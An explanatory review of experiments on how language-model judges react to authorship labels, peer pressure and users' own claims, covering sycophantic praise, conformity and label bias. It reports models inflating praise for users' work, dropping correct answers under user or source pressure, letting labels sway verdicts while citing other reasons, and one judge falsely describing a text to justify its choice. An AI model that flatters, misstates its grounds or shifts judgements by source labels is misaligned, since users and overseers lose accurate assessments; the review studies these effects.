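*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) used real model names as labels. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. The same models then voted for the best post under each title, with no labels, with correct labels, and with two arrangements of false labels.

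Posts generally did better when labeled as Claude's and did worse when labeled as Gemini's, no matter who had written them. With correct labels, each of the three judges gave Claude's posts between 54 and 60% of its votes. Gemini's posts got none of Claude's votes, about 1% of ChatGPT's and 11% of Gemini's own.

A model's reputation can influence a judge more than seeing its own name on the work. Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes when they had no label, 11% when they carried its own name, and 51% when they carried Claude's. Both reputation and ownership affected Claude's votes. It gave its own posts 47% of its votes without labels and 60% under its own name. Their share fell to 18% under Gemini's name but was 54% under ChatGPT's, so a rival's name didn't hurt them in itself.

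These figures overstate how much a name changes the judge's opinion of a single post. Each arrangement relabelled all three posts, and the votes had to add up to 100%, so a post could gain votes just because a competitor now carried Gemini's name. When the judges instead graded the posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness, no grade moved by more than 12 points out of 100. The experiment also used only 30 posts, and Saraf and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

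Models may pick up such reputations from their training data. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models often describe GPT, Claude and Gemini as "top-tier" and associate good writing with them. Gemini's inclusion doesn't fit the penalty that Saraf and colleagues found, so a name's reputation may depend on the judge or the task.

An independent experiment on code found the same kind of disagreement. Three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) reviewed 63 short programs, each in a working and a faulty version, and chose whether to accept the code or test it first. For each version, the experimenter changed only a "submitted_by" tag. Qwen3.6-27B was 19 percentage points more likely to accept code tagged "Claude Opus 4.6" than code with no tag. Invented names also raised its acceptance rate by about 8 points, so only about 11 of the 19 points can be due to Claude's reputation.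 Qwen was less likely to accept code tagged with a name from its own family than code tagged with another model name it recognized.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more cautious whatever name it was given, but least so with OpenAI names. The largest drop, 20 points, came with the label "an external assistant", although that label has no reputation. The three reviewers ranked the names differently. Translating the instructions into Polish changed Qwen's response to invented names from positive to slightly negative. All three reviewers answered without reasoning first, so models that do reason first may respond differently.

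### Named authors and newer judges

Experiments with newer models give little evidence that judges consistently favour their own names. Ansari and colleagues repeated their medical test on 200 questions and told the judges which model wrote each answer. The average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names would not have reduced it. But the measure compares each judge with the other judges, so it can't detect a name's effect if that effect is the same for all of them. If the name Claude Opus 5 had raised its answers equally in all eight judges' rankings, Opus's measured self-preference would have stayed the same.

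*Structured but Fragile* (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok evaluate plans for defending computer networks and shuffled the model names on the plans. Putting a judge's own name on a plan changed the score it gave by an average of +0.33 for ChatGPT, +0.11 for Claude, −0.26 for Gemini and −0.19 for Grok. The median change was zero for all four, and so was the overall average. Each judge made only 27 comparisons, so the differences between judges could be noise.

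Anthropic tested whether its own models grade a transcript differently when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the grades from Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, favoured Claude more.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested a less obvious label, the filename. He asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to grade the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. He had written all four without AI, and he changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Each judge graded each document 152 times under each filename.

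Compared with a filename that contained no name, a rival's name lowered Argon's grades by 0.18 points on average, hardly affected Sol's, and raised Sonnet's by 0.28. Popov's figures imply that the name Claude also raised Sonnet's grades, by 0.18, and that a person's name raised them about as much as a rival's did. Most of Sonnet's increase therefore came from having any name in the filename, and only about 0.10 points came from Sonnet preferring rivals to itself.

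Even this small preference was not consistent. Sonnet graded a book extract 0.56 points lower under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but it graded an exam answer 0.75 points higher. The effect of the name also depended on how Sonnet received the document. Compared with no name, Claude's name raised the exam answer's grade by 0.69 points when Popov put the answer in the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28 when he uploaded it as a file through Anthropic's own software. An average over four documents is therefore weak evidence of how Sonnet would treat another document.

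Popov then had models from the same three families write 90 texts, which allows the effect of the name to be compared with the effect of the writing. Argon scored its own family's texts 0.16 points higher when the filename carried its family's name than when it carried a rival's. For Sol and Sonnet, the difference was about 0.02. With no name in the filename, Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than the other scores would predict, and Sol scored its own family's 0.34 points higher. Sonnet scored its family's texts 0.28 points lower than predicted, which resembles the negative score that Yang and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On written work, these judges therefore reacted more to something in the text than to the name attached to it.

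### Does a label make a model defer?

Eight of the ten judges in Chae and colleagues' experiment lowered their grades when the prompt attributed a selection to "another language model" without naming it, and none reliably raised them, so the result doesn't support the belief that models defer to one another. A user who pastes in database plan Y and says only that another AI wrote it will probably get a somewhat harsher review than one who says nothing about who wrote it. Naming a model that the judge associates with good work can have the opposite effect, but the experiments don't show which names would do this across judges.

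A judge can still grade another model's work above its own when both are labeled. In that experiment, labeling one selection as the judge's own and the other as another model's produced a gap of 0.43 points in favor of the judge's own, for the average judge. If the judge would otherwise have graded the other model's selection a full point higher, that selection would still lead by 0.57 points. In a direct vote between two nearly equal pieces of work, a much smaller shift could change the winner. The same may be true when the conversation only implies the author, as when the model's own plan appears in an earlier assistant turn.

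## Do models judge work more favourably when they think a human wrote it?

Labelling one of two pieces of writing as human-written and the other as AI-written usually makes a model more likely to pick the one labelled human. The effect can be large for literary writing and seems smaller for factual answers. But when models had to bet on predictions or decide whether to adopt other participants' answers, they sided with algorithms and AI systems more often than with humans, so they don't defer to people in general. In all of these experiments, the human was a third party, not the user.

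### One story in thirty styles

In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger ninety-nine times, including as a dream, as a sonnet and in an abusive tone. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models compared Queneau's and GPT-4's versions in the same style and chose the one that matched the style better.

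Some judges saw no labels. Others saw correct labels, which named Queneau and GPT-4, and the rest saw the same labels swapped. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version:

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Suppose, as with position bias earlier, that a judge goes only by the human label in some comparisons and ignores the labels in the rest. The effect of swapping the labels would then equal the share of verdicts that the label alone decided, which is about a third for the models and about a seventh for people. All 13 models reacted to the swap more strongly than people did. Llama 4 Maverick reacted least and GPT-3.5 Turbo most.

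Queneau is a celebrated author, so the labels may have indicated prestige as well as authorship. To check this, Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with two other pairs of labels: "written by a human" against "written by an award-winning AI", and "Human-authored" against "AI-authored". Both repeats produced an effect of similar size. Every labelled pair had one human label and one AI label, so the experiment can't show whether the human label helps or the AI label hurts. Some of the effect probably comes from the AI label, because Chae and colleagues found that the words "another language model" lowered grades even when the judge saw only one piece of work.

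In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 styles and then judged one another's versions against Queneau's. Swapping the labels, so that the AI versions were labelled as human, raised their share of the judges' choices from 39.9% to 65.7%, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4's writing. Each judge saw each pair under both sets of labels and changed its choice in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. Because the net shift was about 26 points, roughly 29% of the choices must have moved towards the text that gained the human label and about 3% away from it.

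The judges' written reasons changed along with their choices. For the Cockney version, Wright respelled nearly every word, while GPT-4 mostly added slang. With correct labels, models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs and praised Wright's spelling as a sign of commitment to the accent. With swapped labels, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 called Wright's text "nearly incomprehensible". Arguments about clarity were more stable. When a judge discussed clarity under both sets of labels, its argument switched to favour the other text in 9% of cases, compared with 30% for arguments about following the rules of the style.

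One of the styles bans the letter "e", a rule that should be easier to check. Wright's text obeys the ban and GPT-4's breaks it nine times, but models chose GPT-4's text in 11 of 38 runs with correct labels and in 23 of 36 with swapped labels. GPT-4o Mini justified one of these choices by claiming that the text never used the letter. People chose GPT-4's text less often with swapped labels, in 6 of 33 answers compared with 12 of 31 with correct labels, but with so few answers the difference could be chance.

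### Experts, humans, models and unknown sources

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested a wider set of labels on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. People had written all the texts, but the prompt attributed each one to a human, a language model or an unknown source. For each pair of labels, the researchers ran every comparison twice, swapping the labels the second time, and measured how much the first text's share of the votes changed.

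For example, GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when that story was labelled "human" and the second "model", and 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. The human label's advantage was therefore 16 points.

| Texts | Judge | Human over model | Human over unknown | Model over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | GPT-4o | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 3 | 5 |
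| Stories | GPT-4o | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 6 | 5 |

Every number is positive, so the order is human, then model, then unknown. Marioriyad and colleagues put "a human expert in the field" at the top, but the evidence for this is thin. They tested the expert label only with GPT-4o, only on the factual answers and only against the unknown source, where it had an 18-point advantage. They infer that experts rank above other humans because the plain human label had an advantage of only 7 points in the same test.

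They also report no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. If four of 100 verdicts change after a swap, all four will change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the advantages of 16 and 22 points on stories.

For the unknown source in this experiment, the prompt stated that an unknown source had generated the text, which may sound less reassuring than leaving the source out. A model label can therefore lead to more favourable judgements than "unknown" but less favourable ones than no label.

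A follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found the same order with six judges, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. In the 2025 experiment, the judges never mentioned the labels in their reasons, and in the follow-up they rarely did so in more than 2% of cases. They wrote about clarity or completeness instead, so a user who reads the reasons will not notice that a label affected the verdict.

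The judges were able to mention a label in their reasons. In the follow-up, some labels gave a date instead of an author, and Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in about half of their reasons on factual answers. Dates could also matter more than authorship. With GPT-4o in the 2025 experiment, an answer labelled as written in 2025 had a 30-point advantage over one labelled as written in 1950, while a human label gave a 4-point advantage over a model label on the same answers.

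### When a human label lowers the score

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, measured how much models agree with statements, not how well the statements are written. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral produced 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which included giving no source and attributing the statement to a person, a person of a stated nationality or a named model.

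When the prompt named no source for a statement, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. When the prompt attributed the statement to the judge itself, agreement fell for three of the four judges and rose slightly for the fourth, o3-mini, but it generally stayed above 85%. The penalty for AI authorship was therefore small here and varied by judge.

One human label, "a person from China", had a larger effect, lowering all four judges' agreement with the statements. Compared with giving no source, it lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6 points overall and by about 24 points on international politics. The model's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, under which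 Taiwan is part of China.

The effect of a human label therefore depends on whom it describes. Haverals and Martin used labels that described either a famous author or an unspecified person, and a label describing someone from an unexpected group may not produce the same advantage.

### Stated trust and bets

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested whether models say they trust human experts or algorithms more, and which they choose to rely on, rather than how they judge texts. In mid-2024 they asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to rate their trust in each from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, which ranged from estimating air traffic to recommending music. All eight models gave the human a higher average rating. The gap ranged from about 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B. Calling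 the algorithm an "LLM agent" widened the gap, and calling it an expert algorithm narrowed it.

The same models then had to bet on either a human or an algorithm. For heart disease, for instance, the prompt showed ten patients with a cardiologist's prediction, an algorithm's prediction and the true outcome for each. The model had $100 to bet on which of the two would correctly predict the next patient's outcome. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the human was the more accurate one in half of the trials. A model that always bet on the predictor with the better record would have bet on the human half of the time.

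The models bet on the algorithm more often than on the human in all six tasks. The algorithm received its smallest share of the bets, 53%, for heart disease, where the cardiologist received 35% and the remaining responses made no clear choice. It received its largest share, 70%, for predicting students' performance. When Bo and colleagues offered two algorithms instead, the models showed no consistent preference, so the words "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the imbalance.

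Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 4 models. Their regression estimates imply the following rates of correct bets on a typical task:

| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
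| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

When the human was the better predictor, the smaller models of 2024 bet on the human less than half the time. Ten examples can be enough to outweigh even a strong general belief in algorithms. For example, if the human got nine predictions right and the algorithm five, a judge with no prior opinion about either one's accuracy should think there is about a 97% chance that the human is more accurate. To bet on the algorithm anyway, the judge would have to start out more than 30 to 1 in favour of algorithms. That belief would be strange for these models, since they had just given human experts higher trust ratings.

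The newer models mostly bet correctly, and their remaining preference for algorithms is of borderline significance (*p* = 0.06). GPT-5's stated trust was slightly higher for algorithms on average, and the other five models had no significant gap. All six rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance, but the average gap was close to zero because they gave humans higher ratings on subjective tasks. The finding that models claim to trust human experts more therefore holds for the 2024 models but not for these newer ones.

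Some of the gap between stated and revealed trust may come from how each was tested. The trust question gave no information about performance, while the bet included a performance record and required a calculation. Bo and colleagues used different formats to follow earlier studies of people. Their result therefore shows that a model's stated trust doesn't predict its choice in another format, but not that the two would differ if the formats matched.

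### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

A model may also conform when other participants disagree with it, meaning that it drops its own answer for theirs. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured conformity in 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked the question again in a new conversation that listed the answers of seven fictional participants. All seven gave the same wrong letter, without reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the group's wrong answer. The nine sets of questions covered school science, logic puzzles and a text version of a classic psychology task on comparing line lengths.

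Soffer and colleagues told the model in one condition that it was an AI assistant taking part in a study with humans and other AI assistants "like you", and labelled each participant as human or AI. In another, the labels distinguished the model's own family from GPT models. A third used two arbitrary groups, Blue and Green. They ran each condition twice, once asking for only the answer and once asking the model to reason first.

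| Who gave the wrong answer | Conformity, answer only | Conformity, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT models | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% | 4.8% |

A model gives up about 17.4% of the answers it would get right alone to a group of AI assistants, and about 11.8% to a group of humans. This 5.6-point difference is statistically significant, but the rate for unlabelled participants (13.3%) does not differ significantly from the rate for humans (*p* = 0.30).

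The models followed participants labelled as human about as much as unlabelled ones, but they followed other outsiders (GPT models and the other colour group) much less. Labelling participants as AI raised conformity by about 4 points.

Reasoning before answering halved conformity to unlabelled participants. It also reduced the difference between conformity to AI assistants and conformity to humans to 0.8 points, which was no longer significant. The effects of model family and colour group also shrank, although a direct comparison still showed about 3 points more conformity to the model's own group than to the other.

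Soffer and colleagues also had one participant give the correct answer. When a human did this against six AI assistants, models answering without reasoning became slightly more likely to follow the assistants' mistake (conformity rose from 17.4% to 20.0%), while models answering with reasoning became slightly less likely to follow it (8.1% to 6.9%). Both changes are only just statistically significant, and the study reports dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number. If the first result is real, it matters when an AI system has to weigh one human reviewer's objection against several AI reviewers' approval without reasoning.

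These models are small or fairly old, and the larger ones conformed less. Every model could answer the question correctly on its own. A model that is unsure of its answer might treat human and AI participants differently, but the experiment didn't test such cases.

### Imitation, deference or inference

Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorbed people's prejudice against machine-made art from their training text and from the human preferences used in later training. This fits the finding that people's and models' judgements shifted in the same direction when the labels changed. It also fits the 2024 trust ratings, in which models gave human experts the biggest advantage on the same tasks as people had in an earlier survey. Bo and colleagues suggest that the change by 2026 may partly reflect a more favourable public view of AI, though better reasoning could also have caused it.

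Imitation might also explain why the models reacted more strongly to labels than people did. A model tends to give the most likely answer rather than a random draw from the answers people would give. If 60% of readers would prefer the text labelled as human-written, a model that always gives the most common answer would prefer it every time. Nobody has tested this explanation on the literary texts, and it doesn't explain the bets. In the experiment that Bo and colleagues adapted, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, whereas the 2024 models preferred the algorithm.

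The results don't support another possible explanation, that developers' training makes models defer to people. Developers train chat models on human ratings, and a habit of agreeing with the user might extend to any human in the conversation. If it did, the models should have followed human participants more than AI assistants and bet on human experts more than on algorithms, but they did neither. Soffer and colleagues point out that such training rewards pleasing the person who receives the answer, not a participant in a study.

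They consider that this training might protect humans from the distrust that other outsiders met, but they also offer a simpler explanation, in which the models assume that unlabelled participants are human. If so, the human label gave them no new information, which would explain why conformity stayed about the same. An experimenter could check this by asking the models who they think the unlabelled participants are.

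The source of a text can also be legitimate evidence of its quality. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right has good reason to prefer the expert's. This would explain why Marioriyad and colleagues found larger effects of human authorship on stories, where quality is hard to establish, than on factual answers. It would also fit their finding that date labels affected GPT-4o more on factual answers than on stories, since facts go out of date. The ban on the letter "e" is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because language models are bad at checking individual letters.

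But models also react to labels that carry no information. The names Blue and Green are unrelated to who is likely to be right, yet they changed conformity more than the difference between humans and AI assistants did. The 2024 models also used good evidence poorly, often betting against the better record. Inference may explain part of the preference for experts, but not the whole pattern. Imitation is the best explanation for the ratings of writing, while the preference for algorithms and AI participants has no established cause.

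### How far models defer to humans

Suppose a user asks a model to compare two plans for moving a firm's database and says that an engineer wrote plan X and an AI wrote plan Y. The experiments on writing suggest that these labels will help X, especially if the plans are close in quality and the user asks a subjective question, such as which is better presented. But nobody has tested human and AI labels on plans, and the models used as judges in those experiments are at least a generation old. In Popov's newer filename test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated a person's name much like a rival model's.

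If the user asks whether engineers or algorithms are more trustworthy for this kind of job, a recent model may well favour neither, or favour the algorithm. That answer doesn't reliably predict whose plan it would pick. If the user supplies a record of past migrations, the model will probably favour whichever has the better record.

If the model has already answered a technical question about the migration correctly, it is no more likely to change its answer when seven engineers all disagree than when seven participants it has no information about do. In the models that Soffer and colleagues tested, seven AI assistants would have been more persuasive than either group, unless the model reasoned before it answered.

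## What changes when the author is the person the model is talking to?

Models often praise a user's own work more than it deserves, and many accept false claims from a user that they would otherwise reject. The excessive praise looks like an effort to please, but the acceptance of false claims may have a different cause. Models give up a correct answer even more easily when a professor or a textbook contradicts it than when the user does, which suggests that they put too much trust in whatever appears in the conversation.

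Researchers call both habits sycophancy. A model is sycophantic towards a user's work when it gives the work more credit than it deserves, and towards a user's beliefs when it accepts a claim because the user holds it. Suppose the user wrote plan X for moving the firm's database, the plan that overlooks what the website writes during the copy. A model that calls the plan excellent shows the first kind. A model shows the second kind if it objects that some records will go missing, then withdraws the objection when the user replies, "I think the copy will catch everything". A model can also show one kind without the other, for instance by praising the plan warmly but standing by its objection.

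### Praise for the user's work

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that chat assistants gave warmer feedback on the same text when the user said they liked it or had written it. They also found that human raters favored answers that agreed with the user. The assistants they tested are now several generations old.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured praise in newer models. They gave each model contributions from imaginary users, such as an answer to an exam question or an argument about a moral dilemma, and estimated how far the praise in the reply exceeded what the contribution deserved:

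excess praise = max(0, *P* − *W*)

*P* is the amount of praise in the reply and *W* is the amount warranted. *W* depends on how good the contribution is compared with what one would expect from that user, so an engineer who solves a simple sum deserves less praise than a five-year-old who does. The researchers calculated excess praise separately for the person, the effort and the result, then combined the three. Two researchers also judged 1,000 replies by hand, and the team used some of these judgements to set the formula's parameters.

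The human judges found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning, 1.0% of its replies on chemistry and none on economics. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 29.6%, 5.7% and 3.8%. The formula put Claude's rates at 41.9%, 0.3% and 1.3%. Both methods found much more excessive praise on moral reasoning than on the other two subjects, but the exact rates depend on the method.

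How much a model flatters the author probably depends on whether the work can be checked, rather than on its subject. The chemistry and economics contributions were answers to exam questions, which are either right or wrong, while a reviewer can call any moral argument thoughtful. With a plan for moving a database, a reviewer can check whether a step works, but has more room for flattery when asked whether the plan is sensible.

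Most of the excess praise went to what the user had produced, not to the user's intelligence or effort. One imaginary teacher offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" "genuinely interesting". The models' praise generally varied much less than the quality of the contributions. When Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's replies by how much praise the user deserved, users in the top tenth deserved nearly 200 times as much as those in the bottom tenth but received only about four times as much.

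Adding "What do you think?" to the same contributions raised the rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Users who want a review will usually ask a question like this.

The study doesn't show that authorship causes the praise. Every contribution came from the user, so the models might have praised a stranger's moral argument just as much. Whether praise is excessive is also partly a matter of opinion. Two experienced schoolteachers who judged some of the replies agreed only moderately with the researchers (an average kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

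### "I believe" and "they believe"

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the user's influence by attributing the same belief to either the user or someone else. It tested seven open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions, adding a wrong answer introduced by either "I believe" or "they believe". Compared with "they believe", "I believe" raised the models' agreement with the wrong answer by an average of 13.6%, and all seven models showed the effect.

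Changing the pronoun also changes who holds the belief. In "They believe the answer is B", the belief is held by someone outside the conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of grammar from the effect of the belief being the user's.

Wang and colleagues also had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. This changed each model's agreement by at most 4.4%. But Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that a third party's credentials can matter a great deal. They suggested a wrong answer in one of two ways, either as the user's own guess or as the view of a Stanford professor. The table shows how often each model switched to the suggested answer on questions that it had first answered correctly, when it had to answer without reasoning:

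| Model | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 16% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 22% |

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and their results for Qwen are hard to reconcile. Qwen followed a third-person professor far more than the user in one study, but in the other it followed first-person statements more, even when the third person was an expert. The wording may explain the difference. A Stanford professor's suggested answer is a familiar kind of evidence, whereas the other study gave its expert a generic description that the models seem to have largely ignored. Attributing a claim to a third person therefore doesn't reliably make it less persuasive to a model.

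Reasoning before answering usually made models less likely to follow a suggestion. It reduced how often Qwen followed the user's suggestion from 38% to 8%, and the professor's from 84% to 21%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more likely to follow both. When a model followed a suggestion after reasoning, its reasoning sometimes contained calculation errors or one-sided arguments that supported the suggested answer. Most models were easier to sway when their first answer was wrong, and all were easier to sway on questions without a correct answer. Many of the questions people ask about plans should be of this kind.

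### Personal disputes in the third person

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models side with the user in personal disputes. The study used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts whose top-ranked reply said the poster was. Each model judged each story twice, once as the user told it and once in a neutral third-person version. Another model then decided which of the two replies blamed the poster more.

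Let *a* be the share of disputes in which the poster gets more blame in the third-person version, and *b* the share in which the poster gets less. Counting ties as one half, the score is

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)/2 = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

A score of 0.5 means that telling the story in the first person gives the user no advantage on balance. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50. The older open-weight model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so the share of disputes in which it was more lenient to the user was 12 percentage points higher than the share in which it was harsher.

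The result counts against the idea that current models automatically take the user's side. But shifts in opposite directions can cancel out to give an average near 0.5, and these users hadn't asked the models to approve a piece of work.

Isley and colleagues also measured the models' receptiveness, which means engaging with the other person's view while remaining free to disagree. When they rewrote human replies to be more receptive, 97.9% of the replies kept their original verdict, but the rewrites scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy. Some of these measures count validation and a positive tone as sycophancy, so a high score doesn't prove that a reviewer has been lenient with the user.

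Asking for a warmer tone can change the verdict. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When each model wrote its reply first and then rewrote it to be more receptive without changing the judgement, Claude scored 0.48 and Gemini 0.50. So, at least for personal disputes, it seems to matter whether a model softens its tone while judging or afterwards.

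### The same claim from different sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give the fullest comparison between the user and other sources. They gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and to two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. For each question that a model answered correctly, they added a sentence supporting one wrong option and measured how often the model switched to it. They chose the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3-70B, found most plausible, so that the error would be tempting.

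The sentence gave the claim to one of several sources:

- the user, as in "I believe the answer is B";
- a neutral third party, such as a friend of the user;
- a credible source, such as a professor, a textbook or several experts who agree;
- a lookup tool that the model itself had called.

The models followed the user more often than the neutral third party, but they followed credible sources, especially the tool, much more often than the user. Most models followed an answer that the user said came from the tool nearly as often as one that came directly from the tool. The patterns were similar when the user challenged a model's answer with "Are you sure?"

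The researchers also told the models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed its wrong answer more often as the percentage rose. In another test, the user and a second source backed different wrong answers to the same question. When a model changed its answer, it usually sided with the more credible source over the user, often by a large margin.

A model can reasonably follow a credible source that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a model considers answer A 18 times as likely as answer B, and a source that is right 90% of the time says B. If half of the source's wrong answers are B when A is right, it says B 90% of the time when B is right and 5% of the time when A is right. Its statement is therefore 18 times as likely if B is right, so the model should now consider A and B equally likely. If the source is right only half the time, its statement is just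 twice as likely if B is right (50% against 25%), and A is still 9 times as likely as B.

Shapira and colleagues use this kind of reasoning as a standard, not as a description of how models work. By that standard, a model shows belief sycophancy when it moves further towards a user's claim than the user's likely accuracy justifies. A reviewer should therefore sometimes change its mind when the author objects, because the author may know something about the work that the reviewer doesn't.

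### Resisting users and accepting good evidence

A model that rarely defers to users may be good at spotting weak claims, or it may just stick to its answers even when they are wrong. To distinguish the two, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the model had first answered incorrectly, and for these they suggested the correct answer. This made half of the suggestions true and half false.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
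|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

These averages combine true and false suggestions, so they don't show directly how often each model was misled, but they do set limits. Opus could have accepted at most about 54% of the true suggestions from credible sources, even if it rejected all the false ones. It therefore kept at least about 46% of its own errors when a credible source supplied the correct answer. Sonnet must have accepted at least about 96% of the false suggestions from credible sources.

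Opus looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet, but mainly because it changes its answers less often for anyone. The source's credibility made a difference of 6 percentage points for Opus and 20 for Sonnet. Neither model is clearly the better judge of evidence, because Sonnet changes its answers too easily for both kinds of source and Opus rejects too many good corrections.

Differences between models could just reflect how confident each one is in its first answer, so the researchers also tested the same models with instructions to resist the user. The instructions didn't mention other sources, but they made the models less willing to follow credible sources as well as the user. The two reductions were strongly correlated (0.87) across the four frontier models.

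The researchers then looked for a common mechanism inside two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified 1,000 weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) that supported giving way to the user, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen, and set them to zero. On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, Llama then gave way 37.5% of the time instead of 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4% instead of 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing.

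The models also became worse at accepting corrections. When a reliable source gave the right answer, Llama shifted towards it about half as much as before, and Qwen about three-quarters as much, measured in log-odds. The models still performed about as well as before on most general tests.

The researchers also selected weights using only claims from reliable sources. About 30% of these weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama had also been selected for sycophancy. Weights selected for recalling facts overlapped by only about 1%. The shared weights suggest that these models handle a user's claim and a textbook's claim partly in the same way, although nobody has repeated the test in the larger models.

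Removing the weights did not consistently make feedback on users' work less positive. Across mathematics, arguments and poems, Llama's average score for positive feedback hardly changed, and Qwen's rose from 42.2 to 47.9. A developer could therefore make a model less sycophantic about users' beliefs and still have it overpraise their work.

An instruction to avoid being overly agreeable lowered the scores, from 49.4 to 25.3 for Llama and to 29.1 for Qwen. But the measure can't show whether the feedback became fairer or merely harsher. The same instruction also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, the set of exam questions, from 57.0% to 35.9%.

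### Approval or misplaced trust?

A common explanation for sycophancy is that models learn to seek approval because people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers train models on those ratings. Shapira and colleagues argue that this explanation puts too much emphasis on the user. In their account, a model treats any statement in the conversation as evidence, and becomes sycophantic when it gives the user's statement too much weight.

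Researchers tested the idea that models agree with users to win their approval. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer.

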